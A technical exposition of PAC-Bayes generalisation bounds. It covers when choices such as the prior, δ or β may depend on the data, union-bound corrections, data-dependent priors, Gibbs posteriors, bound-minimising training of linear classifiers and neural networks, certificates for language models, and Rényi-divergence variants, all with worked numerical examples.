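Suppose the learner picks the predictor with the lowest empirical risk, 0.34, and applies Hoeffding's inequality as if that predictor had been fixed in advance. The inequality adds √(log 20/200) = 0.12 and gives an upper limit of 0.46, which is below the true risk. A limit computed this way is too low only when the predictor makes 37 errors or fewer. This happens on 0.6% of samples for a predictor fixed in advance, but on 99.8% of samples for the best of the 1,000, since only one of them has to make so few errors.

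With a uniform prior and all of Q's weight on the best predictor, the divergence is log 1000, or 6.91. The right-hand side of the kl bound is then

(6.91 + log(20/0.05)) / 100 = (6.91 + 5.99) / 100 = 0.129,

and inversion gives a limit of 0.59, which is valid. It would be wrong only if the best predictor made 25 errors or fewer, which happens on about 0.03% of samples. The Occam bound is also valid here and slightly tighter, at 0.56. The learner could go on to search over posteriors that mix several good predictors and might find a limit a little below 0.59. On a sample in G, however, no search can bring the limit below 0.5, because that is the true risk of every posterior.

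Seldin describes a problem with far more predictors to select from. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day, and the learner may use any mapping from IDs to answers. Suppose the learner sees 1,000 random draws, with replacement, from 2,000 students, which include about 787 different students. Many mappings fit this sample perfectly, but the learner can only guess the answers for the unseen students, so the true risk of the mapping it selects is about 0.30.

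Suppose the prior is uniform over all 2^2000 mappings. If Q puts all its weight on one mapping that fits the training data, the divergence is 2000 log 2, and the kl bound with δ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 0.75 on the risk. If Q is spread evenly over every mapping that fits, the divergence falls to about 787 log 2 and the limit to 0.42. The learner can compute both limits and keep the smaller one without changing δ.

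### What the user must fix in advance

A choice may depend on S if it affects neither the random variable X_P(S) nor the threshold that defines G.

| Choice | May it depend on S? | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior Q | Yes | Absent from X_P(S) and from the threshold |
| Prior P | No | Weights the average in X_P(S) |
| Penalty Δ, including Catoni's β | No | Appears in the exponent of X_P(S) |
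| Failure probability δ | No | Sets the threshold |
| λ in the PAC-Bayes-λ bound | Yes | Enters only when we solve the kl inequality for p |
| A constant in the training objective | Yes | Affects only which Q the search finds |

As the last row shows, Germain and colleagues could choose Catoni's parameter by cross-validation because they used it to find a posterior and then reported the kl bound, which does not contain the parameter. They would have needed a correction to report Catoni's bound with the cross-validated value.

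Choosing δ after seeing S is less serious than the other cases. Reducing δ raises the threshold, so the good set for δ = 0.05 lies inside the good set for δ = 0.001. A user who chooses between these two values this way therefore still has a valid bound with probability at least 95%, but cannot claim 99.9% confidence when they choose 0.001.

For β, each value has its own random variable,

X_β(S) = E_P[exp(N C_β(R_S(h), R_D(h)))],

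with a mean of at most 1 and its own good set of probability at least 1 − δ. If the user picks β after seeing S, the proof needs S to lie in the good set for that particular β, and nothing in it ensures this. The situation is the same as in statement (1), with β in place of Q.

Applying Markov's inequality to the largest X_β(S) over all β does not repair the proof, because the mean of this maximum is no longer at most 1. For a single predictor with true risk 1/2 and N = 1,000, it is about 21. Foong and colleagues call minimising over β without a correction "illegal". The proof fails, but the inequality that this minimisation would give, the conjectured kl bound, may still be true.

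### Choosing from a grid

The usual remedy is the same union bound as for a list of penalty functions. One fixes K values of β before seeing the data and applies the bound to each with δ/K in place of δ. This adds log(K)/N to the right-hand side.

In the running example, N = 1,000, q = 0.05, the divergence is 20 and δ = 0.05. On the grid 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, the best value is β = 1, which gives a limit of 11.4%. A user who had fixed β in advance would have got 11.1% with β = 1 and 13.4% with β = 2. The extra term in the kl bound is log(63.2)/N at this sample size, so a grid of up to 63 values adds no more than that term. According to Foong and colleagues, Catoni's 2007 monograph already used a union bound to optimise β approximately.

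The grid can be infinite if the failure probabilities are unequal. Seldin uses the series 1/(j(j + 1)), which sums to 1 over all positive integers j. Giving the j-th value a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)) adds log(j(j + 1))/N to its bound, which is 0.0047 for the tenth value when N = 1,000.

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* contains both a bound that needs a grid and one that does not. The first has a parameter κ in the exponent, and an appendix covers a finite set of values by replacing log(1/δ) with the logarithm of their number divided by δ. The main bound avoids κ by working with the square of the gap between true and empirical loss, which leads to a square root of the divergence. To make that easier to minimise, the paper uses the identity

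√x = min over λ > 0 of ( x/(2λ) + λ/2 ).

The algorithm can adjust λ as often as it likes, because the identity is pure algebra and comes after the probabilistic step.

The same algorithm recomputes its guarantee on fresh data every 20,000 steps in a run of a million steps, with δ = 0.1. Under the paper's assumptions, each of these roughly 50 guarantees holds with probability at least 90%, but a user who wanted to deploy the policy with the best guarantee would need to compute each one with δ/50.

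A union bound also covers a choice among several priors. Germain and colleagues replaced δ by δ/7 to cover seven candidate priors. In experiments with kernels, which determine the features available to a linear classifier, they also tried 15 kernel widths, using δ/15 when choosing only the width and δ/105 when choosing both the width and the prior. With 250 examples left for computing the bound, choosing among the seven priors adds 0.0078 to the right-hand side, and choosing among the 105 combinations adds 0.0186.

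For a finite list of priors, we can get the same result without a union bound. Let P be the equal mixture of P_1, …, P_7. Since P(h) is at least P_i(h)/7 for every h,

KL(Q||P) ≤ KL(Q||P_i) + log 7.

The mixture is a single prior fixed in advance, so the ordinary theorem applies to it. Its bound is at least as good as the bound from the best candidate prior with δ replaced by δ/7.

### Priors trained on part of the data

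A user may train the prior on one part of the sample, S₁, and compute the bound on the remaining N₂ examples, S₂. For every S₁, the good set has probability at least 1 − δ over S₂, so the guarantee also holds when S₁ is random.

Germain and colleagues built their seven priors from the first half of the training set. Each prior was fixed given that half, but they used the second half to choose among the priors, so the factor of 7 was necessary.

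An ordinary test set is an extreme case of this construction, in which the prior puts all its weight on one predictor trained on S₁ and Q = P. The divergence is then zero, and the kl bound reduces to the test-set bound that Foong and colleagues call the Chernoff bound, plus log(2√N₂)/N₂. In the coin-flip example, a learner could pick the best predictor on the first 50 examples and test it on the other 50. Its error there would be about 0.5, and the limit would be 0.72. This is higher than the earlier 0.59 because only 50 examples remain and the predictor's measured error is no longer lowered by lucky selection.

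Different predictors can also have different held-out sets. Seldin describes a method due to Thiemann and co-authors in which each of m predictors trains on r examples and the remaining N − r serve to measure its error. The user picks the training subsets without looking at the examples, and the held-out sets may overlap. The relevant random variable is then

Σ_j P(j) exp( (N − r) kl(v_j, R_D(h_j)) ),

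where v_j is the error of predictor h_j on its own held-out examples. Those examples are fresh for h_j, so each exponential has a mean of at most 2√(N − r). The terms depend on one another, but the mean of a sum is the sum of the means regardless of dependence. The kl bound therefore holds for every weighting of the m predictors, with N − r in place of N.

### Bounds for a single draw

The bound for one predictor drawn from Q, with a log-ratio in place of the divergence, belongs to a family called disintegrated bounds. The user can deploy the drawn predictor without further randomisation. For the binary kl, a result of Rivasplata and colleagues implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ over both S and a single draw h from Q_S,

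kl(R_S(h), R_D(h)) ≤ (1/N) [ log( Q_S(h)/P(h) ) + log( 2√N/δ ) ].

Here Q_S is the posterior that a fixed algorithm returns for S. The proof applies Markov's inequality to

exp( N kl(R_S(h), R_D(h)) ) · P(h)/Q_S(h),

whose mean over S and h is at most 2√N. Unlike X_P(S), this random variable contains the posterior. The good event is a set of pairs (S, h), and it changes with the algorithm.

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) therefore require a deterministic algorithm, chosen in advance, that turns S into a posterior. The algorithm may minimise a bound or any other function of S. But the guarantee covers only one draw from the posterior, so the user cannot draw repeatedly and keep the best result. Suppose Q_S is the uniform prior over the coin-flip predictors, with N = 100 and δ = 0.05. The log-ratio is zero, and the right-hand side is 0.060. If the user keeps drawing until the best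 of the 1,000 predictors comes up, the resulting limit is below 0.5 whenever that predictor has made 32 errors or fewer. This happens on about 18% of samples, whereas δ allows 5%. To choose among ten draws, the user would have to apply the bound to each with δ/10. With an averaged bound, the user can compare ten posteriors on the same sample without dividing δ.

The log-ratio also varies from draw to draw, which makes it hard to minimise during training. Viallard and colleagues replace it with a Rényi divergence, a generalisation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that depends on the whole posterior. Their bound has a worse dependence on δ than the corresponding averaged bound. In one setting, the extra term is log(8/δ²)/N, or about 0.002 with 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05. They expect their bound to be looser in theory than the log-ratio bound, but found it more stable to optimise and better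 in their experiments.

### Bounds in expectation

Another kind of result averages over samples and has no failure probability. Fix any rule that assigns a posterior Q_S to each sample, take the inequality that Jensen's inequality and change of measure give for each S, and average it over S. Since the mean of log X_P(S) is at most the logarithm of its mean,

E_S[ Δ(R_S(Q_S), R_D(Q_S)) ] ≤ (1/N) ( E_S[KL(Q_S||P)] + log I_Δ(N) ).

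This holds for any rule, including one that minimises a bound, but it describes only the rule's average performance over many samples and gives no bound for the sample in hand. The user also cannot compute the average divergence from one sample.

For a non-negative penalty, Markov's inequality turns the bound on the average into a high-probability bound, but a much looser one. Suppose the rule in the running example always produced a divergence of 20. The average kl would be at most 0.0241, and a bound with 95% probability would require multiplying this by 20, giving 0.483. With an empirical risk of 0.05, the upper bound on the true risk would be about 49%, compared with 11.7% from the usual kl bound. The usual proof applies Markov's inequality before taking the logarithm, so its bound depends on δ through log(1/δ) instead of a factor of 1/δ.

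A parameter such as β is easier to choose when the bound is in expectation. With the linear penalty β(p − q), the average gap between true and empirical risk is at most β/8 plus the average divergence divided by βN. The best β depends only on the average divergence, which is a constant for a given rule and distribution, so no grid of β values is needed. The reinforcement-learning paper has a similar bound with a parameter κ, and notes that applying Markov's inequality to it would give a guarantee only for a κ fixed beforehand.

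### Estimating the Gibbs risk by sampling

The theorem uses the exact empirical risk R_S(Q), an average over every predictor under Q. Germain and colleagues use Gaussian posteriors over linear classifiers, for which this average has a formula. They avoid the exponential-form posterior that minimises Catoni's bound because they would have to approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method whose precision they could not control. For neural networks there is usually no formula for R_S(Q), so the user has to estimate it by drawing predictors from Q.

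If the draws are independent, a second confidence bound covers the error. Draw m predictors from the final Q and average their empirical risks to get an estimate q̂. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

kl(q̂, R_S(Q)) ≤ log(1/δ′) / m.

Inverting this gives an upper limit on R_S(Q), which the user puts into the PAC-Bayes bound in place of q. The total failure probability is at most δ + δ′. In the running example, suppose 0.05 is an estimate from 1,000 draws and δ′ = 0.01. The limit on R_S(Q) is then 0.074, and the limit on the true risk rises from 11.7% to 15.0%. With 100,000 draws, the limit on the true risk is 12.0%. The draws must be fresh, because a search for Q that was guided by the same predictors may have favoured a posterior that happened to do well on them.

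## Learning algorithms that minimise the bound

A learner can use a PAC-Bayes bound as a training objective because the bound holds for every posterior at once. When β is fixed, there is a formula for the posterior that minimises Catoni's bound. The kl bound is harder to minimise because it defines the limit on the true risk only implicitly.

### The Gibbs posterior

With β fixed, Catoni's bound increases with βq + (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ))/N. Since N and δ are fixed too, minimising the bound amounts to minimising

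βN·R_S(Q) + KL(Q||P).

The exact formula for the gap in the change of measure inequality gives the solution. With φ(h) = −βN·R_S(h), it becomes

βN·R_S(Q) + KL(Q||P) = KL(Q||Q*) − log Z,

where

Q*(h) = P(h) exp(−βN·R_S(h)) / Z and Z = E_P[exp(−βN·R_S(h))].

Z does not depend on Q, and KL(Q||Q*) is zero only when Q = Q*, so the minimiser is Q*, the Gibbs posterior. Germain and colleagues derive it with Lagrange multipliers instead. Q* stays close to the prior when β is small and concentrates on the predictors with the fewest training errors as β grows.

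Take a uniform prior over 1,000 predictors, with N = 100, β = 1 and δ = 0.05. Suppose ten predictors have an empirical risk of 0.05, ninety have 0.10 and the other 900 have 0.50. The Gibbs posterior puts 94% of its weight on the first group and nearly all the rest on the second. The objective is then 9.55, and Catoni's bound is 18.6%. Spreading Q evenly over the best ten gives a bound of 18.7%, and putting all the weight on one of them gives 21.9%.

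The formula resembles Bayes' rule and, with a suitable β, coincides with it when the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct output. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) show this in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*. They assume that this loss lies between a and b, and rescale it to [0, 1]. With β = b − a, the factor exp(−βN·R_S(h)) is proportional to the likelihood of the data, so the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior. In the original units of the loss, the minimum of the objective is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare models. Any other β raises the likelihood to the power β/(b − a).

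For an infinite family, Z is usually too hard to compute. Seldin describes two solutions. One is to use a finite family, as Thiemann and co-authors do. The other is to restrict Q to a convenient class such as Gaussians, but then the objective may no longer be convex in the parameters of Q.

### Minimising the kl bound

The kl bound gives the upper limit p̄ as the solution of kl(q, p̄) = c, where c is the bound's right-hand side. Although there is no formula for p̄, we can find its gradient by differentiating both sides of the equation. A small change in the posterior changes q by dq and c by dc, and the limit changes by

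dp̄ = ( p̄(1 − p̄)/(p̄ − q) ) · ( dc + log( p̄(1 − q)/(q(1 − p̄)) ) · dq ).

A learner can then invert the bound numerically at the current posterior, compute this gradient and take a gradient descent step. The logarithm that multiplies dq is the value of β at which Catoni's penalty equals the kl. Each step therefore goes in the same direction as a step on Catoni's objective, with β adjusted as the search proceeds.

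In the running example, with N = 1,000, q = 0.05 and p̄ = 0.117, the logarithm is 0.93. Lowering the empirical risk by 0.01 therefore lowers the bound as long as the divergence rises by less than about 9.

Germain and colleagues used this method for linear classifiers in 2009. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor extend it to any posterior with differentiable parameters and remark that later work seems to have overlooked it.

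Most of that later work minimises an explicit relaxation instead. The PAC-Bayes-λ bound suits this purpose because each of its two variables has a simple optimum when the other is fixed. The best posterior for a fixed λ is the Gibbs posterior with λ in place of β, and the formula given earlier yields the best λ for a fixed Q. Alternating between the two updates never increases the bound. However, the bound is not jointly convex in Q and λ. Seldin notes that Thiemann and co-authors found conditions under which the procedure reaches the global minimum, and cases in which it does not.

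In the example with 1,000 predictors, starting from λ = 1 gives a PAC-Bayes-λ bound of 31.1%. Updating λ to 0.82 lowers this to 30.1%, and further rounds change it by less than 0.1 percentage points. The learner can then compute the kl bound for the final posterior without the relaxation, which gives 21.6%.

García-Pérez and colleagues also tighten the explicit bounds. One of their results improves on Tolstikhin and Seldin's by halving the last term:

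p ≤ q + √(2qc) + c.

In the running example this lowers the limit from 15.6% to 12.9%, which is also below the quadratic bound.

### Linear classifiers: the 2009 experiments

Germain and colleagues tested bound minimisation on linear classifiers, which predict the sign of w·x for a weight vector w and a feature vector x. Their prior is a Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, centred at w₀, and their posterior is the same Gaussian centred at w. The divergence is then ½‖w − w₀‖², and the empirical risk is

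R_S(Q) = (1/N) Σ Φ( y w·x / ‖x‖ ),

where y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a.

The length of w controls the amount of randomness. Suppose every example is on the correct side of the boundary, with y w·x/(‖w‖‖x‖) = 0.5. With w₀ = 0 and ‖w‖ = 4, the empirical risk is Φ(2) = 0.023 and the divergence is 8. Lengthening w to 6 cuts the risk to Φ(3) = 0.0013 but raises the divergence to 18. The classifier that uses w itself makes the same predictions in both cases, because the sign of w·x doesn't depend on the length of w.

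With w₀ = 0, Catoni's objective is

β Σ Φ( y w·x / ‖x‖ ) + ½‖w‖².

The support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training linear classifiers, minimises the same expression with max(0, 1 − y w·x) in place of Φ. Because this loss is convex, SVM training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, whereas the PAC-Bayes objective may have several.

The user would normally deploy the classifier with weights w. Because Q is symmetric about w, this classifier makes the same predictions as the majority vote under Q, so its true risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk.

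The experiments compared three algorithms:

- PBGD1 centres the prior at 0 and minimises the kl bound on all the training data.
- PBGD2 uses half the data to build seven candidate priors, by minimising Catoni's objective with β = 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million. It then minimises the kl bound on the other half, corrected for the choice among seven priors.
- PBGD3 minimises Catoni's objective with a prior centred at 0 and chooses β by cross-validation.

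Germain and colleagues ran them on 19 binary classification tasks with between 104 and 4,062 training examples, using δ = 0.05. In one set of experiments, they used decision stumps (rules that compare one attribute with a threshold) as features and compared the algorithms with AdaBoost. In the other, they used features from a Gaussian kernel and compared the algorithms with the SVM. The table gives four of the decision-stump results. Each cell contains the kl bound on the Gibbs risk, followed by the test error of the deterministic classifier.

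| Task | Training examples | PBGD1 | PBGD2 | PBGD3 | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usvotes | 235 | 0.207, 0.085 | 0.165, 0.060 | 0.261, 0.060 | 0.346, 0.055 |
| Haberman | 144 | 0.422, 0.273 | 0.465, 0.267 | 0.424, 0.273 | 0.590, 0.260 |
| MNIST, 0 or 8 | 500 | 0.191, 0.015 | 0.062, 0.011 | 0.262, 0.006 | 0.528, 0.008 |
| Mushroom | 4,062 | 0.130, 0.046 | 0.030, 0.016 | 0.150, 0.002 | 0.200, 0.000 |

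PBGD2 had a lower bound than PBGD1 on every task except Haberman, with both kinds of features, although it computed the bound on only half as many examples. The learned prior helped because a posterior centred far from 0 has a large KL divergence from a prior centred at 0. On Mushroom, if PBGD1's empirical Gibbs risk was close to its test value of 0.065, its bound of 0.130 implies a divergence of about 83. PBGD2's prior was centred on a long weight vector pointing in a good direction, so its posterior moved much less from the prior. Its bound of 0.030 implies a divergence of at most about 53, even if the posterior made no training errors.

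Doubling that bound guarantees a risk of at most 6% for the deterministic classifier, whose test error was 1.6%. In other cases the doubled bound is nearly useless. With kernel features, PBGD3 learned a deterministic classifier that distinguished the letters A and B with a test error of 0.001. The corresponding Gibbs predictor had a test error of 0.408 and a bound of 0.485, so the doubled bound was 0.97.

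### Neural networks

A neural network's many weights tend to make the divergence large. Langford and Caruana computed a PAC-Bayes bound for small randomised networks in 2001. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy trained a Gaussian posterior over the weights of a larger network by stochastic gradient descent on a relaxation of the kl bound. They used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and obtained a non-vacuous bound (better than the trivial limit) even though the network had many more parameters than training examples.

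*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) developed this approach further. Its posterior gives each weight its own mean and standard deviation. At each training step, the algorithm draws each weight as its mean plus its standard deviation times fresh noise, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradients for the means and standard deviations.

The zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere, so it gives no useful gradient. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore trained with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. They capped this loss by keeping probabilities at or above 0.00001, and rescaled it to [0, 1]. They used the square-root, quadratic and PAC-Bayes-λ bounds as training objectives. After training, they computed a separate certificate for the zero-one loss from the kl bound, estimating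 the empirical risk with 150,000 draws from the posterior. The total failure probability was 0.035.

They compared priors centred at random initial weights with priors trained on part of the data. The results below are for the quadratic objective. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Random guessing gives an error of 0.9 on both datasets.

| Data and network | Prior | Certificate | Test error of the randomised network | Test error of the prior's mean |
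|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Random | 0.3155 | 0.0921 | 0.8792 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Half the data | 0.0279 | 0.0202 | 0.0202 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Random | 0.2165 | 0.0513 | 0.9478 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Half the data | 0.0155 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% of the data | 0.1806 | 0.1463 | 0.1490 |

For comparison, Dziugaite and Roy's 2018 method with differentially private priors gave a certificate of 0.21 and a test error of 0.12 on MNIST with the same fully connected architecture. A less private version reduced the test error to 0.06, but the certificate rose to 0.65.

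The small certificates come from the learned prior, as the last column of the table shows. The network at the prior's mean is already about as accurate as the final posterior, which stays very close to the prior. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the divergence between the two is only a few units. García-Pérez and colleagues therefore regard this approach on CIFAR-10 as equivalent to holding out a test set, but more complicated.

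They use only priors fixed without data, which give much weaker certificates. Their abstract describes "the first non-vacuous generalization bounds on CIFAR-10 for neural networks". Given the earlier results in the table, this can be true only for such priors. Their best CIFAR-10 certificate is 0.738, for a four-layer network with 9,946 parameters. On MNIST, their best is 0.315 with the fully connected architecture, almost the same as the 0.3155 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported five years earlier.

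These certificates do not cover the network that uses the mean weights, because the factor of 2 applies to the majority vote and the mean network may predict differently from the vote. In the first row of the table, the mean network had a test error of only 0.0558, but certifying it would need another argument. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) gives an exact formula for the extra term needed to cover the mean network. The term is the difference between the loss at the mean weights and the average loss under Q, computed on the whole distribution, minus the same difference computed on the sample. For smooth losses, the paper bounds this term using the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the weights.

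### Certificates for language models

The best-known bounds for large language models are of the Occam type. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Lotfi and co-authors (2024), and a sequel from the same year compress a model and give it a prior probability based on its compressed length in bits. A model with seven billion weights at two bits each takes 14 billion bits, so log(1/P(h)) is about 9.7 billion. The bound can be informative only if N is also in the billions, so the sequel treats tokens, the words or word fragments in a text, as the examples. Because tokens in a document depend on one another, the sequel replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one for dependent sequences.

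*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes the resulting guarantee for LLaMA2 as a PAC-Bayes bound. The guarantee has the same complexity term as a PAC-Bayes bound for a point mass, but it involves no randomised predictor and no search over posteriors. The paper notes that the guarantee covers the two-bit version of LLaMA2 and may not hold for the original.

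Prompts are much shorter than models. If a user keeps the model fixed and searches only for a good prompt, the predictors are strings of tokens, and a bound for one chosen prompt is again essentially an Occam bound. With a uniform prior over strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log(1/P(h)) is 216, which is too large for a useful bound with 100 examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors to address this.

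Recent bounds for next-token prediction are still far above the measured loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with an empirical loss of 7.37 bits and a loss of 15.62 bits for guessing uniformly from the vocabulary. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, the empirical loss 6.43 and the guessing loss 17.97. Both bounds use a calibration sample of 200,000. With a sample of 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rises to 20.11 bits, which is higher than the guessing loss.

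### Is a valid bound a good training objective?

A bound can hold for every posterior and still be a poor guide to which has the lowest true risk. Learning aims to find that posterior, but minimising the bound also favours posteriors for which the bound is tight. These two goals conflict whenever the gap between the bound and the true risk varies more across posteriors than the true risk does.

In the experiment on Mushroom, PBGD1 minimised the kl bound directly and had a test error of 0.046. PBGD3, which chose β by cross-validation, had a looser bound but a test error of only 0.002. Seldin also observes that choosing β by cross-validation usually works better than choosing it by the bound.

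Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the divergence tends to dominate training and often keeps the posterior close to the prior. When they multiplied the divergence by a thousandth or less during training, the test error of the convolutional network with a random prior fell from 0.0513 to 0.0305, while its certificate rose from 0.2165 to 0.2824. In a more extreme case, García-Pérez and colleagues trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that two of their three objectives left the posterior equal to the prior, with zero divergence and an error above 0.9.

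Part of the trouble comes from the relaxations. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that the direction of the gradient matters more than the size of the approximation error, and that an explicit bound can give the divergence too much or too little weight relative to the empirical risk. Training the same five-layer network with the gradient of the kl bound itself produced a certificate of 0.756. They also corrected for the mismatch between cross-entropy and the zero-one loss by estimating the ratio of the two during training. On MNIST this lowered the kl objective's certificate from 0.356 to 0.325. When they also tuned the weight of the divergence, all three objectives reached 0.315. These corrections help the optimiser find a small bound, but they do not remove the conflict with test error.

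The conflict is much milder with a learned prior. The convolutional network on MNIST then had a test error of 0.0104, close to the 0.0092 from ordinary training without a bound. On CIFAR-10, the 15-layer network had an error of 0.1463, compared with 0.1413 from ordinary training. In 2009, PBGD2 was competitive with AdaBoost overall, although AdaBoost was significantly better on Mushroom. The prior accounts for most of the accuracy, but minimising the bound sometimes improves it further. For a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a prior trained on half the data, the PAC-Bayes-λ objective reduced the error from 0.2518 to 0.2307. It also gave the loosest certificate of the three PAC-Bayes objectives, 0.3730.

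The bound can also help choose among trained models. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between a network's certificate and its test error. They then used the certificate, without a validation set, to choose settings such as the learning rate. With 30,000 examples, a union bound over 42 million combinations of settings would add only 0.0006 to the right-hand side of the bound.

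A learner can also train with any objective and compute the certificate afterwards. The evidence favours minimising the bound when a good prior is available and the user wants a certificate along with the predictor. A user who cares only about accuracy does better with ordinary training when the prior is uninformative.

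## Replacing the divergence, and what each inequality costs

The divergence KL(Q||P) enters the proof only at the change of measure. That step can instead use any other inequality that relates averages under Q to averages under P, and the remaining steps then give a new theorem. Bégin et al. (2016) use the Rényi divergence.

### The Rényi change of measure

For an order a > 1, the Rényi divergence is

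D_a(Q||P) = (1/(a − 1)) log E_P[ (Q(h)/P(h))^a ].

The Rényi divergence of order a > 1 tends to KL(Q||P) as a falls to 1, and is never smaller. Both equal log(1/P(U)) when Q is the prior restricted to a region U. For other posteriors, a higher order gives more weight to the predictors with the largest ratio Q/P. For example, suppose the prior is uniform over 1,000 predictors, and Q puts half its weight on one of them and spreads the other half evenly over all 1,000. The KL divergence is then 2.76, while the Rényi divergence is 3.35 for a = 1.1 and 5.52 for a = 2.

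The new change of measure comes from Hölder's inequality. Let a′ = a/(a − 1), so that 1/a + 1/a′ = 1. For any non-negative function φ,

E_Q[φ] = E_P[ (Q/P) φ ] ≤ ( E_P[(Q/P)^a] )^(1/a) · ( E_P[φ^a′] )^(1/a′).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by a′ gives

a′ log E_Q[φ] ≤ D_a(Q||P) + log E_P[φ^a′].

The new inequality is useful because it has a power of φ on the right, where the KL version has an exponential. Replacing KL with D_a in the KL version is also valid, but it gives a weaker inequality because D_a is at least as large as KL.

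The rest of the proof barely changes. Set φ(h) = Δ(R_S(h), R_D(h)) for a non-negative convex penalty. Jensen's inequality bounds Δ(q, p) by the Q-average of φ, and the Hölder step moves that average to P. Markov's inequality then applies to the P-average of Δ^a′, which does not involve Q. After the swap, the binomial count and the supremum, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

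log Δ(q, p) ≤ (1/a′) [ D_a(Q||P) + log( J_Δ(N, a′) / δ ) ],

where

J_Δ(N, a′) = sup over r in [0, 1] of Σ_{k=0}^{N} C(N, k) r^k (1 − r)^(N−k) Δ(k/N, r)^a′.

Maurer's lemma still extends the result to other losses in [0, 1], because raising a non-negative convex function to a power of at least 1 keeps it convex.

### The chi-squared bound and the price in δ

With a = 2, a′ is also 2, and E_P[(Q/P)²] equals χ²(Q||P) + 1, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. For the penalty |p − q|, the sum in J_Δ is the variance of a binomial count divided by N², or r(1 − r)/N, which is at most 1/(4N). Exponentiating the theorem gives

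p ≤ q + √( (χ²(Q||P) + 1) / (4Nδ) ).

The chi-squared bound is explicit and easy to prove, but it loosens quickly as δ shrinks. Markov's inequality introduces a factor of 1/δ in both versions of the theorem. The KL version takes the logarithm of this factor, while the Rényi version takes its a′-th root, which is a square root when a = 2. With N = 1,000 and Q = P, the chi-squared bound adds 0.071 to the empirical risk at δ = 0.05 and 0.50 at δ = 0.001. McAllester's square-root bound, with 2√N for the moment term, adds 0.060 and 0.074 at the same values of δ.

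χ² + 1 is the exponential of D_2, which is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the running example's KL divergence of 20 makes χ² + 1 at least 485 million. At N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is vacuous unless D_2 is below 5.3.

An order close to 1 removes most of this effect. For a = 1.1, a′ is 11, and the factor from δ = 0.05 is 20^(1/11) = 1.31. With the squared penalty 2(q − p)² and N = 1,000, the largest average of (NΔ)^11 is about 6.5 million, so the theorem gives NΔ ≤ exp((D_a + log(6,500,000/δ))/11). The KL theorem with its exact moment term gives NΔ ≤ KL + log(7.6/δ). The table lists the resulting limits on p − q at δ = 0.05 when Q is the prior restricted to a region, which makes the KL and Rényi divergences equal.

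| Prior probability of the region | Divergence | KL, squared penalty | Rényi with a = 1.1, squared penalty | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.071 |
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.224 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 0.077 | 0.072 | above 1 |
| e^(−20) | 20 | 0.112 | 0.130 | above 1 |

The Rényi limit is slightly lower for divergences between about 1 and 13. Beyond that, the exponential makes it higher, and the user would need an order still closer to 1 to keep it lower. As with β in Catoni's bound, the user must fix the order before seeing the data.

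### Measuring the looseness step by step

Bégin and colleagues also measured how much each of the four inequalities loosens the bound. This requires the true risk of every predictor, so they built a distribution they knew completely, in which each example is a uniform random draw from the 8,124 records of the UCI mushroom dataset. They drew the training set from these records with replacement and ran AdaBoost to get the posterior weights.

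They repeated this with three families of predictors, each with a uniform prior. The first had 440 predictors, consisting of 220 decision stumps (ten thresholds on each of 22 attributes) and their inverses. The second had 500 weak decision trees of depth 3, and the third had 500 stronger trees of depth 6. They trained each tree on 100 examples drawn from the full dataset. For the penalties kl and 2(q − p)², they computed the right-hand side after each inequality and converted it to a risk, the r ≥ q at which Δ(q, r) equals that value. They used a = 1.1, which was close to the best order throughout.

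For a given vote and penalty, the final Rényi bound was slightly tighter than the KL bound, but the intermediate steps differed more. With weak voters, the Rényi change of measure was much tighter than the KL one, but later steps, mainly Markov's inequality, removed most of that advantage. With the strong trees, Markov's inequality added little slack, but the supremum over risk loosened the Rényi bound with the squared penalty. The supremum did not loosen the KL theorem with the binary kl, because the risk r cancels.

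The earlier example of Markov's looseness helps to explain why a tighter change of measure gained so little. In that example, every predictor is a copy of one function with true risk 1/2, and N = 1,000. With Q = P, the change of measure is exact in both the KL and Rényi versions. With the squared penalty, NΔ is about 0.23 on a median sample, but the limit after Markov's inequality is 5.0 in the KL version and 5.5 in the Rényi version. The limit depends on the mean over all samples, so a change of measure that is tight on one sample improves the final bound only if it also leads to a smaller divergence or a smaller mean.

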